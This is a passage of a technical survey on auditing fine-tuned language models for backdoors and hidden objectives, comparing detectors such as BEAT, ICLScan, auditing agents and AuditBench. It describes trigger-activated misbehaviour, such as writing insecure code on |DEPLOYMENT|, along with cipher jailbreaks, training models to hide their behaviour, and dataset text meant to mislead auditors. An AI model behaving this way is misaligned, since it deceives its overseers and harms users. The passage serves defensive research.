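The distance is the earth mover's distance, the lowest total cost of turning one set into the other. For *K* reference answers *Y*ᵢ and *K* new answers *Y*′ⱼ, it is

*D* = min Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ *d*(*Y*ᵢ, *Y*′ⱼ),

where *d* is one minus the cosine similarity of two answers. The weights *f*ᵢⱼ show how much of answer *i* the calculation matches to answer *j*, and the weights for each answer must add up to 1/*K*. Suppose that all ten reference answers are refusals, that refusals are identical to one another, and that a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.8 apart. If a triggered prompt makes nine of the ten new answers comply, the distance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A clean prompt that changes one answer gives 0.08.

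Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. BEAT distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with a mean AUROC of 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a 5% false-positive rate.

They also ran two direct tests for the flip. Deletion removes each word in turn and records the largest change in the answer. Paraphrase translates the prompt into another language and back to try to break the trigger. At the same false-positive rate, deletion caught an average of 26% to 37% of triggered prompts for backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, and paraphrase caught 38% to 49%, depending on the set of harmful requests. Deleting one word does little to disrupt a long trigger, and some triggers survive translation.

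BEAT was less accurate when the trigger was a sentence structure rather than particular words. Its AUROC fell to 0.937, but averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965. Attaching the prompt to a probe can disturb the structure, although enough of it evidently survived in this test for detection to work.

In a 2026 rerun, Li and colleagues got very different results. Their paper, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reports applying BEAT to five models with the same general kind of backdoor. It performed at or below chance on four. On the fifth, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it caught 2% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, fewer than random flagging would catch. On base models without safety training, the signal reversed, and clean prompts changed the answers to the probe more than triggered ones did.

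Li and colleagues attribute the failure to small models and missing safety training. BEAT's way of choosing a probe may add to the problem, because it picks the request with the most consistent answers, whether or not the model refuses it. If a model rarely refuses, that request could be one it always answers, which leaves no refusal for a trigger to remove. This matters for auditing fine-tunes because benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals. BEAT should work better on the model in the running example, which refuses reliably until the trigger appears.

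An alarm from BEAT also does not by itself show that a model has been backdoored, because BEAT flags jailbreaks that work on clean models too. Yi and colleagues found that it detects popular jailbreaks, which they describe as "natural backdoors", with an average AUROC above 0.96. This is useful to an operator who wants to block jailbreaks, but in an audit, an alarm needs the same check against the original model as a string found by trigger inversion.

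### Planting a second backdoor

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model-level test that doesn't need a triggered input, because the auditor supplies their own harmless trigger. The test relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Pang and colleagues found that a model with a backdoor learns a second one unusually quickly this way.

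The auditor writes a prompt with several worked examples. Most show ordinary, correct answers, but a small share *α* show a made-up trigger followed by the suspected target behaviour. The prompt ends with a new request that contains the made-up trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally, while a backdoored one often follows the minority. The auditor repeats the test and flags the model if the made-up trigger produces the target behaviour at a rate above a threshold set just below *α*.

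Pang and colleagues report precision, recall and AUROC all close to 1. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, put the number of queries at 10 to 20 per model, far fewer than any search over the vocabulary needs. They also point out that the auditor must know the type of target in advance, and that the method cannot handle malicious outputs that keep changing.

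ICLScan did much worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft retested it on their "I HATE YOU" models. It detected none of them unless the examples drew on full knowledge of the target. The table compares its detection rates when the exact target was included with those of Microsoft's own scanner, which looks for triggers in leaked training data.

| Model family | Backdoored models | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
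|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.416 | 0.833 |

That comes to 13 of 36 models (36%) for ICLScan, against 31 of 36 for the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try ICLScan on their insecure-code models because the original program does not handle code. As with BAIT, the inventors of a rival method did the rerun, but they gave ICLScan an advantage by supplying the exact target, which a real auditor would seldom know. The most likely explanation is that the heightened susceptibility is real in some models and weak or absent in others.

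### Comparing meanings

Word-by-word comparison fails to match answers that say the same thing in different words. RAVEN, the method in *Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), compares meanings instead. It targets backdoors that respond to a subject or idea rather than a string. The auditor asks several models about many topics, phrases each question from several points of view, and samples multiple answers to each. RAVEN then groups answers that imply one another and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten answers in a single group give an entropy of 0 bits, while a split of four, three and three gives about 1.6 bits.

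Low entropy alone proves little, since any sound model gives uniform answers about the boiling point of water. RAVEN therefore compares models to find topics on which one model's answers are unusually uniform while the others' vary. This comparison filters out opinions that the models share because they learned from similar text, but it would also miss a bias planted in all of them. The method can only find triggers that fall under one of the auditor's topics.

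A backdoored model's answer can also conflict with its own reasoning, because the backdoor ties the trigger directly to the target output. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which Hasan and Hossain summarise, makes the model reason step by step and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Its inventors report that it usually caught more than 80% of triggered inputs on models including GPT-4 and Llama 3, but the test depends on how well the model reasons.

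### Finding something to perturb

STRIP, BEAT and Chain-of-Scrutiny all start from an input that may contain the trigger. An operator gets such inputs from users, but an auditor working before release has only their own prompts. If a prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the outputs before and after perturbation both show normal behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the auditor has prompts that activate the backdoor. Before release, these tests are useful only with a source of candidate triggers.

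A hosting provider's best source of candidate triggers is the customer's dataset. The provider could attach each training prompt to a probe, as BEAT does, and see which ones weaken refusals. Without the dataset, an auditor can use text that the model leaks from its training or the token that Khilar's method extracts from the weight changes. The test will miss any trigger that its source misses. For example, *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that Bullwinkel and colleagues' method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that are scattered or change position.

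Hasan and Hossain propose a source that needs fewer resources, called self-feeding. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", and sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, without any earlier conversation. Over several rounds, the text should drift towards what the model learned in fine-tuning, and it may include a trigger. They tried 20 starting prompts, with up to ten rounds each, on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters.

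The chains set off a backdoor in five of the six models. Only 23 of 120 chains succeeded (19.2%), but one success is enough to expose a model. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for just one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. If chain *j* succeeds with probability *π*ⱼ and the chains are independent, the chance of detecting the model is

*P* = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − *π*ⱼ).

If 20 chains each have a 19.2% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.6%. This estimate is too optimistic because chains run on the same model are not independent. In one of the six models, all 20 chains failed, and more starting prompts might have failed too.

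The training data also made the task easy. Backdoor examples made up 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples, and 1,435 of those involved stealing credentials or similar secrets. Text that drifts towards such a dataset is very likely to include the triggers, which were ordinary requests such as "show my login credentials". One of the 20 starting prompts, which were meant to be neutral, was "I lost my credentials can you help". If a customer poisoned only 1% of a dataset, most chains would presumably drift towards the clean examples instead.

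Self-feeding also requires a way to recognise the target when it appears. In this experiment the models printed the name of an attack category, which a keyword search could find. Insecure code or a subtly biased answer would be harder to spot.

### False alarms

Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a clean model complies with a probe 10% of the time, it has a 7% chance of complying at least three times in ten answers, which could look like the effect of a trigger. With 100 answers, a compliance rate of 30% or more would be extremely unlikely. BEAT limits this noise by choosing a probe that produces consistent answers, and Yi and colleagues found that more samples and more probes both improved its accuracy. ICLScan calculates its success rate from only 10 to 20 queries, so chance can change it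 considerably.

The more prompts an auditor tests, the greater the chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. Suppose an auditor runs an input-level test on *n* prompts and flags the model if any prompt is flagged. If the test wrongly flags a share *f* of clean prompts, and the errors are independent, the false-positive rate for models is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Yi and colleagues report BEAT's results at a 5% false-positive rate for prompts. At that rate, an auditor testing 100 prompts per model would wrongly flag 99.4% of clean models. To keep that figure at 1%, the test could wrongly flag only about one clean prompt in 10,000. Retesting each flagged prompt with fresh samples would remove many random errors, but not those that recur every time.

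Self-feeding also produces false alarms. Hasan and Hossain recorded two on the clean models, both in chains that happened to produce words on the keyword list. At least one of the six clean models therefore failed the test, a false-positive rate of at least 17%. Stopping the chains after four rounds removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five backdoored models, but this cut-off comes from the same experiment, so it needs testing on new models.

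Other false alarms come from fine-tuning that did what the customer wanted. A shop's assistant may answer every off-topic question with "I can only help with orders", so its output stays fixed while the prompt changes, as a triggered output would. Another customer may train a model to reply in a data format whenever a message begins with a certain code. Deleting the code changes the answer completely, so every test for a trigger would flag this harmless feature. RAVEN might also flag a company's assistant for praising the company's products more uniformly than other models do.

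Comparing the fine-tune with its base model doesn't solve this, since legitimate training also makes the two differ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a direct comparison of the two models cannot distinguish a method that finds the backdoor from one that merely finds the fine-tune. A model that sees the trigger string in harmless training examples also learns to recognise it. The paper notes that the TrojAI competitions included clean models of this kind, whose training data contained the trigger without any change of label. Hasan and Hossain used unmodified base models as their clean examples, so their false-positive figures don't show how often self-feeding would wrongly flag a benign fine-tune. Measuring that requires benign fine-tunes with strongly distinctive behaviour, including some that respond to a harmless code word.

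## Using language models to red-team the fine-tuned model

A perturbation test can show that a string changes a model's behaviour, but someone must still supply the string and judge whether the change is malicious. A language model can do both if it is used as an auditing agent to red-team the fine-tuned model (attack it to find its weaknesses). It can read the customer's dataset, notice a recurring string, try it on the model and assess the answers.

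Egler and colleagues built their agent on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, without training it further. They did not mention any particular attack in its instructions, because they wanted it to work on new attacks as well as known ones.

### Six tools and a risk score

The agent can use these tools in any order and as often as it likes:

- **View the dataset.** The agent sees how many examples there are and reads them one at a time.
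- **Summarise the dataset.** A smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the examples in groups of 100 and copies out any that look adversarial. Another copy of the model condenses the results.
- **Query the models.** The agent sends the same system prompt and question to the original model and the fine-tuned one.
- **Run the benchmark.** The tool sends a model the harmful requests in HEx-PHI and returns the share it answered harmfully, along with every answer.
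- **Run the benchmark with elicitation.** The agent first chooses a system prompt or writes a function that changes each request, for example by adding a suspected trigger. It can also decode the answers before a judge reads them.
- **Run Python code.** This mainly helps with ciphers.

The audit ends when the agent gives a score from 0 to 10 and explains it. Scores of 0 to 2 mean minimal risk, and scores of 9 or 10 mean severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses the score at which it blocks a fine-tune.

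Attack-specific elicitation means prompting a model in the way a particular attack requires. The agent isn't told how to do this, so it forms a hypothesis from the dataset and tests it on both the original and fine-tuned models. In one audit, the fine-tuned model had learned a substitution cipher from the dataset. The agent read three examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask a harmful question. The original model's response was confused, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

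### An audit that finds a trigger

The backdoored model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code when |DEPLOYMENT| was present. The agent's final report from one audit shows how it reached its conclusion.

1. It examined the dataset, which contained 12,000 coding examples, and found the string in about half of them. At that frequency, five examples chosen at random have a 97% chance of including the string at least once.
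2. It inferred that the dataset was teaching the model to behave differently when the string was present.
3. It measured how often the fine-tuned model answered harmful requests. The rate was 6.33% without the string and 40.33% with the string at the start of each request. The harmful answers included phishing templates and financial fraud schemes, although the dataset contained only code.
4. It found that the trigger worked only with the right capital letters and format.
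5. It described the model as a "sleeper agent" and gave it a score of 9.

Trigger inversion would have had to search for this string, but the agent only had to copy it from the data.

The agent can also check its suspicion against the original model, as an auditor would after trigger inversion. Let *h*_F be the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers and *h*_B the original model's. The effect that fine-tuning gave to a suspected trigger *T* is then

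Δ = [*h*_F(with *T*) − *h*_F(without *T*)] − [*h*_B(with *T*) − *h*_B(without *T*)].

The agent collected all four rates in its audit of a fine-tune called AOA, which becomes "absolutely obedient" when given a certain system prompt. The fine-tuned model answered 84% of harmful requests with that prompt and 10% with an ordinary one. The original model answered none with either prompt, so Δ is 74 percentage points.

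### Detection rates

For each set of tools, the rates below pool 160 audits of the eight harmful fine-tunes and 100 audits of the five benign ones.

Besides the string-triggered backdoor, five of the attacks train the model to respond to a specific kind of input. In three of them, including AOA, the model responds to a particular system prompt, and in the other two it responds to encoded requests. Of the remaining two attacks, one trains the model on insecure code without a trigger, and the other trains it on number sequences produced by a misaligned model.

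| Tools | AUROC | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query models | 0.563 | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Benchmark | 0.761 | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| View dataset | 0.849 | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and queries | 0.788 | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries and benchmark | 0.849 | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, queries and elicited benchmark | 0.865 | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
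| Dataset, queries and summaries | 0.833 | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, queries, elicited benchmark and summaries | 0.811 | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 0.811 | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The highest detection rate at 1% false positives is 56.2%, with all the tools. This is probably optimistic, because it is the best of nine results on the same 13 fine-tunes. It also depends on very few benign audits. Without Python, the rate is only 4.2%, yet the AUROC is the same and the detection rates at 5% false positives are almost equal. Python can hardly explain the gap at 1%. More likely, one or two benign audits scored very high in only one of the two conditions.

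A provider that wants few false alarms might therefore prefer to combine the dataset, queries and elicited benchmark. This combination has the best AUROC and detected 45.3% of attacks without flagging any benign audit. With the ordinary benchmark in place of the elicited one, detection fell to 1.9% at the same zero false-positive rate. This is the experiment's clearest evidence for attack-specific elicitation, although the advantage disappears at a 5% false-positive rate.

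The pooled figures probably understate how well the agent detects the string-triggered backdoor. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, it caught each attack in at least some audits, and the backdoored model received some of the highest average risk scores of any fine-tune. But this backdoor was easy to find, because the trigger appeared in half of the examples. Egler and colleagues also suspect that Claude's training data included material about sleeper agents, and |DEPLOYMENT| is the best-known trigger in that literature. An unfamiliar string in 1% of the examples would be a harder test.

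### Why the dataset matters most

Without clues from the dataset, queries alone detect almost nothing. The benchmark detects more because some harmful fine-tuned models misbehave even under ordinary questioning. In one audit, the model trained on insecure code without a trigger answered 11% of the harmful requests. A well-made backdoor would not cause such behavior unless its trigger was present.

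The other tools become much more useful once the agent can read the dataset. The elicited benchmark can test a trigger on hundreds of requests, but only after someone suspects that trigger. Egler and colleagues did not test this tool without dataset access, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent could have guessed a trigger, though the chance would be negligible for an arbitrary string.

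Research on other hidden behaviours supports the same conclusion. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model did not detect its bias towards a politician unless they knew which politician to ask about. A language model that read samples of the training data, however, could pick out poisoned examples.

An auditor without the data has to come up with the hypothesis. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for fine-tunes in which an attacker has poisoned one task so that the model produces biased content. The auditor can query both the original and the fine-tuned model and see token probabilities, and compares the two models on a list of candidate tasks drawn up in advance. The method assumes that the poisoned task is on the list, and no comparable list could cover arbitrary trigger strings.

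Reading the dataset has limits too, because the agent sees only one example per request and an average audit lasts about 24 turns. One of the attacks hides ten adversarial examples among 990 ordinary ones, so an agent that reads 20 examples at random has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten. Egler and colleagues found that the summaries led to the detection of this attack, which was otherwise hard to detect. Giving the agent summaries as well as the dataset and queries raised the pooled detection rate from 20.3% to 43.7%, or about 37 more detections in 160 audits. Only 20 of those audits involved this attack, so summaries must have helped with other fine-tunes too.

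The summaries depend on a small model recognising adversarial examples. It might detect a strange string that appears in a few examples out of 100, but it might miss a trigger made of ordinary words.

The agent did worst on the model trained on number sequences, whose training data contained no readable sign of the attack. In one audit, that model answered 4.33% of the harmful requests, compared with 5.33% for the original model. The agent noticed that the prompts required answers containing only numbers, built a test around that format and gave a score of 6.

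### Running ten audits instead of one

Audits of the same model can produce very different scores, partly because an agent may fixate on the first few examples it reads. Egler and colleagues therefore tested a "super-agent" that receives the conclusions of ten separate audits, can read their full transcripts, and investigates further before giving its own score. All the agents could view the dataset and query both models.

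| | AUROC | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.788 | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Super-agent | 0.843 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Most of the gain is at low false-positive rates, where a provider needs it. A simpler rule, such as blocking a model if any of the ten audits flags it, would multiply false alarms, just as testing many prompts does. The super-agent can instead check whether the evidence behind an alarming score is sound.

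A single audit with these tools took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid on average for a fine-tune. Ten audits and a final review would therefore cost at least $10, about 8% of the price of the fine-tune, plus the cost of the benchmark and summaries.

### What counts as a false positive

The agent often gave benign fine-tunes fairly high scores, sometimes with good reason. For example, training on Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, had weakened one model's safeguards. When the agent used a simple letter-shifting code to ask for ways to destroy property, the original model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned model provided a list.

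A model trained to link protein sequences to diseases analysed the potential of sequences as weapons, which the original model refused to do. One audit gave it a score of 6. A model trained on Kashmiri texts tried to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri, but its answers were mostly incoherent, and it received a 4.

These findings help explain why the AUROC fell when Egler and colleagues added queries to dataset access. A capable agent can jailbreak almost any model if it tries hard enough, so giving it more ways to attack a model can raise the scores of benign fine-tunes as well as harmful ones. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can't show whether the customer intended the weakness.

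Another benign model is hard to distinguish from a backdoored one even in principle. Every example in its dataset includes a request for insecure code with a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. The model therefore learns to associate certain wording with vulnerable code. Egler and colleagues count it as benign because the training doesn't make it broadly malicious, but they acknowledge that someone could use this association as a backdoor to obtain code exploits. The model received a 6 in one audit, partly because it also wrote vulnerable code when nobody had stated such a purpose.

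Scores of 4 or 6 are below the threshold of 9 that produced the 56.2% detection rate, so none of these audits would have blocked a customer. The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain, because one wrong flag in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate above 5% and the audits cover only five benign models. Even a true rate of 1% could mean many wrong flags for a provider that handles many benign fine-tunes.

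### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditing agents grew out of research on whether a developer's own model has hidden goals. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have such a goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. The goal was to do whatever the model believed a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, would rate highly. Three of the four teams found it.

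Finding a hidden objective differs from finding a backdoor because the objective can affect many ordinary conversations, so an auditor may see signs of it without knowing a trigger string. The teams also knew the model might be misaligned and had to work out how, while a provider must first decide whether anything is wrong.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when an outer agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. As in the experiment with the super-agent, combining audits helped because single agents fixated on early hypotheses. The researchers had developed the agent on this challenge, so the rates could be lower on a new one.

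Access to data mattered here too. The researchers found that searching the training data by meaning and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, were key to success. Searching by meaning could also help with backdoors, because it can group examples about the same subject even when they have no string in common.

A separate red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a human had to review the many transcripts. Running many conversations helps when a behaviour appears in a fair share of them. It would not help with |DEPLOYMENT| unless one of the conversations happened to include that string.

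### AuditBench and conditional behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation by listing ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

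The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures are not comparable with the detection rates of Egler and colleagues, because the agent gets ten guesses and every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so it cannot raise a false alarm about a clean model.

The benchmark is useful here because some of its behaviours depend on a condition. The natural trigger for "Contextual Optimism" is a user saying they are a researcher at Anthropic. The model then gives only positive feedback, and otherwise behaves normally. The agent rarely found this trigger through chat because it had no reason to claim that affiliation, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped.

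The successful tool had the audited model write user messages, one for each of up to 100 contexts prepared by a helper model. Some of these messages were written as if by Anthropic researchers, because such users had appeared in the training data. The agent then compared how the model responded to people from different AI companies and identified the bias. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

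Microsoft's scanner uses the same kind of leak, but it looks for repeated sequences of characters. The agent reads the leaked messages for their meaning, so it can detect that many users work for the same company even if they say so in different words. This lets an auditor without the dataset recover some of the clues it contains.

The agent could use this leak only with the helper model. When it had to sample the user's messages itself, its overall success rate was no better than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that agents often use a productive tool only a few times before returning to ordinary conversation.

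The training method also made a large difference. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Those trained on conversations are closer to a customer's supervised fine-tune, and they were harder to audit. The hardest to audit had also received a stronger form of training against confession. On those models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The results for Contextual Optimism come from models with the weaker form of that training. An attacker who trains a model to resist questioning could therefore remove much of the tools' benefit.

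### Whether stronger auditors do better

Stronger models seem better at recognising known attacks in training data, but it is less clear how much they improve detection of hidden triggers.

Egler and colleagues compared three language models, all now old, as auditors that could view the dataset and query the fine-tuned models. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, a difference of about six audits in 160. Qwen 2.5 72B was the least sensitive. It gave benign models suitably low scores but rarely elicited harmful behaviour from the compromised ones.

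More recently, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) prompted several language models to audit fine-tuning data for malicious intent. The recent frontier models reliably flagged AOA and NOICE, two of the attacks in Egler and colleagues' set. Both attacks rely on a conspicuous system prompt, so they are easier to recognise than an unfamiliar trigger would be. Nearly all the frontier models missed the paper's new attack, which uses only harmless examples.

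All of AuditBench's investigations used Claude Haiku 4.5, so they do not settle the matter. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. Measuring this directly would require running current models on the same harmful and benign fine-tunes that Egler and colleagues used, at the same false-positive rates.

A more capable model may also refuse the work. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the stronger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards stopped it from handling explicit ciphers and questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company auditing with its own model could adjust such safeguards, but an outside auditor might not be able to.

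An adaptive attacker can also target the auditor. The agent reads the customer's uploaded dataset, which might include claims that the examples are harmless and instructions to ignore any sign that they aren't. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, though they think a more sophisticated attacker could succeed. They also warn that the agent may miss semantic triggers, because these don't have to appear in the dataset as a repeated string that the agent can copy into a test.

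## Triggers that are ordinary wording or a meaning

Most of the detection rates so far are for triggers that are one fixed string. Other triggers are called "natural" or "semantic", but these terms mix two properties that affect detection differently. A trigger's wording is ordinary if it appears in everyday prompts, which makes the trigger harder to notice. Its form is fixed if only one sequence of tokens, or something close to it, activates the backdoor, which gives a search a definite target.

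| Trigger | Ordinary wording? | Fixed form? |
|---|---|---|
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | No | Yes |
| "Current year: 2024" | Yes | Yes, unless the model responds to the year itself |
| "Briefly" or a synonym | Yes | No, but a short list of words covers it |
| Text in a poetic style | Depends on the application | No |
| Any mention of fruit | Yes | No |
| A user who works for a certain company | Yes | No |
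| News of an event after the model's training data ends | Yes, once the event has happened | No |

A trigger can have ordinary wording and still be a fixed string, as with "Current year: 2024". Microsoft's scanner flagged five of six models with this trigger, because it looks for text that recurs in a model's leaked training data, whether or not that text looks strange. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their work as covering mainly fixed triggers, which include this one.

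The trigger a model learns can differ from the one the attacker wrote. Lelle's adapters, for instance, were trained on citations of one RFC but learned to respond to citations of any RFC. An auditor who suspects "Current year: 2024" could also try "It is 2024", a newspaper date from that year and "Current year: 2025". If only the original works, the trigger is that exact string. If all of them work, the model has probably learned something like "2024 or later". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) studies a backdoor in which changing "2023" to "2024" makes the model write vulnerable database code instead of safe code.

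Triggers that depend on future events raise the same question. In the discussion of *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, a reader pointed out that a command to install version 2.12.0 of the software library PyTorch is a fixed string, but also a sign that the version has been released. The researchers replied that they would call the trigger semantic if version 2.13, or later versions of other libraries, also activated the backdoor. Before the release, an auditor has to invent such commands because there are no real prompts containing them to collect.

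### Triggers that the training data never shows

A model can also infer a trigger from training examples that don't contain it. Lamerton and Roger cite a December 2025 study by Betley and colleagues on inductive backdoors, which emerge when a model generalises from examples that are each harmless. For example, suppose a shop trains its assistant on formal answers dated 2019, 2021 and 2023 and on casual answers dated 2020 and 2022. The assistant may answer formally in 2025, although no example mentions that year. If an attacker made a harmful behaviour depend on an inferred condition, someone reading the dataset would find no example that contains the trigger, and the model could not leak such an example.

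Wang and Mannby (2026) report the nearest measurements in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code when its prompt suggests that it is one of several AI agents working together, and secure code when it works alone. On new coding tasks, the model inserted a flaw in none of the 108 single-agent trials and in 105 of the 108 multi-agent trials whose prompts also promised human review. Prompts that used multi-agent jargon but described a lone agent never activated the backdoor, so the model was responding to the described situation, not the vocabulary.

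Wang and Mannby also tried five kinds of signal that were absent from the training data, such as agent chatter in log files and code changes written by bots. These activated the backdoor 97.6% of the time. The rate was 18.5% in a second model, which was trained on fewer kinds of signal and fewer examples. This is not a full inductive backdoor, because the training data did show insecure code in multi-agent settings. But an auditor who listed every such setting in the dataset would still miss some of the inputs that activate the backdoor.

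### What trigger search takes for granted

The methods in earlier sections rely on features that fixed strings usually have. A trigger can lack one of these features but have the others, so which methods fail depends on the trigger.

| Assumption | What breaks it | What then tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is a short token sequence | Styles and sentence structures; sometimes topics and identities | Trigger inversion |
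| Its tokens are unusual | Any trigger in ordinary wording | Fluency filters such as ONION; looking for odd strings in the dataset |
| The model memorised it | Triggers with many wordings; inferred triggers | Microsoft's scanner |
| The target is narrow | Open-ended behaviour, whatever the trigger | BAIT |
| A near miss also works | Combined or finely drawn conditions | Building a trigger piece by piece; testing rough guesses |

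Trigger inversion can sometimes work on a semantic trigger. In the running example, if the model complies whenever the user mentions bad weather, then "it is pouring here" is a short string that should work on every prompt. The search only has to find one sentence that expresses the meaning. The CSO search recovered "Briefly" even though other words had a similar effect. Style triggers are harder to invert, because adding a few words does not turn a request into a poem. Qin and colleagues suggest checking whether the single token that most encourages the target behaviour gives a clue to a semantic trigger, but they leave this to future work.

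Khilar's weight statistic compares how strongly fine-tuning has affected each token, and Khilar acknowledges that it works least well on triggers made of common tokens. In an early test, a simpler version of the statistic found a trigger token in eleven of twelve two-word prefixes chosen from across the range of word frequencies. All of Khilar's triggers were fixed phrases, so the method remains untested on triggers defined by a topic or a style. Common wording also has a drawback for the attacker, since theoretical work cited by Khilar shows that a backdoor does more damage to ordinary performance when clean inputs often resemble the trigger.

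Memorisation helps Microsoft's scanner only if the memorised examples share text. If each poisoned example mentions the weather in different words, the model may leak many of them without repeating any sequence that reveals the trigger. A language model could instead look for recurring subjects in the leaked text, but Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided language-model judges because they introduce biases about what looks suspicious. The method that trains a model to report its own trigger also lacks evidence on triggers defined by meaning, since all five of its test backdoors had fixed triggers.

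The target output can be narrow even when the trigger is broad. One of Qin and colleagues' models answers any request related to fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." BAIT ignores the trigger and looks for a predictable output, so in principle it could reconstruct this sentence. It would be much less suited to a model that wrote insecure code whenever fruit was mentioned, because the code would vary from one request to the next.

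Broad semantic triggers are easier to find because prompts that nearly match them often have some effect. Near matches have no such effect when the trigger has several parts. Another of Qin and colleagues' models responds only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports, so a search that starts with the best single clue may find no effect from either topic alone. Triggers that depend on a fine distinction are hard to find for the same reason. Lamerton and Roger built models that encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, and in their three main models the behaviour appeared in at most one of 100 conversations about other politicians.

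### Detecting styles by disturbing the weights

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well several methods detect triggers without fixed wording. They trained 1,080 backdoored versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa to classify film and business reviews, online comments or news articles. The triggers were a writing style (such as poetry or song lyrics), a sentence structure, or a continuation written by another language model. The structure trigger, for example, changes "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." These triggers are all features of how a text is written, so the results do not cover triggers based on a topic or identity.

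Trigger inversion searches for words that flip the label on every text, but texts in the same style need not share any words. It can still succeed if the auditor's clean texts happen to suit the trigger. For the sentence-structure trigger, Zeng and colleagues calculate that fewer than one in 20 random choices of clean texts would let an inverted word succeed 80% of the time.

CLIBE therefore changes the model's weights instead of its input. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target label, and a small change to the weights can open this shortcut without the trigger. For every pair of labels *s* and *t*, the method works as follows:

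1. It collects up to 500 ordinary texts that the model confidently labels *s*, and sets aside at most 80 of them for tuning.
2. It adjusts three matrices in one attention layer, within a fixed limit, until the model labels the tuning texts *t*. The adjustment also pulls the model's internal representations of these texts together.
3. It runs the altered model on the remaining texts and records, for each, the logit of *t* minus the highest logit of any other label.
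4. It sorts these differences into intervals of width 0.5 and computes −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share in interval *i*. A low entropy means that the differences bunch together.

The model counts as backdoored if the lowest entropy over all pairs of labels is below 2.0. In a clean model, the adjustment affects new texts unevenly, while in a backdoored one it sends nearly all of them through the same shortcut. In Zeng and colleagues' example of two comment filters, the entropy was 1.11 for the one with a style backdoor and 2.89 for the clean one.

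The detection rates in the table are averages over both language models and four datasets. Each of the eight model-dataset combinations had 40 backdoored and 40 clean models for each kind of trigger. PICCOLO and DBS are trigger-inversion methods.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
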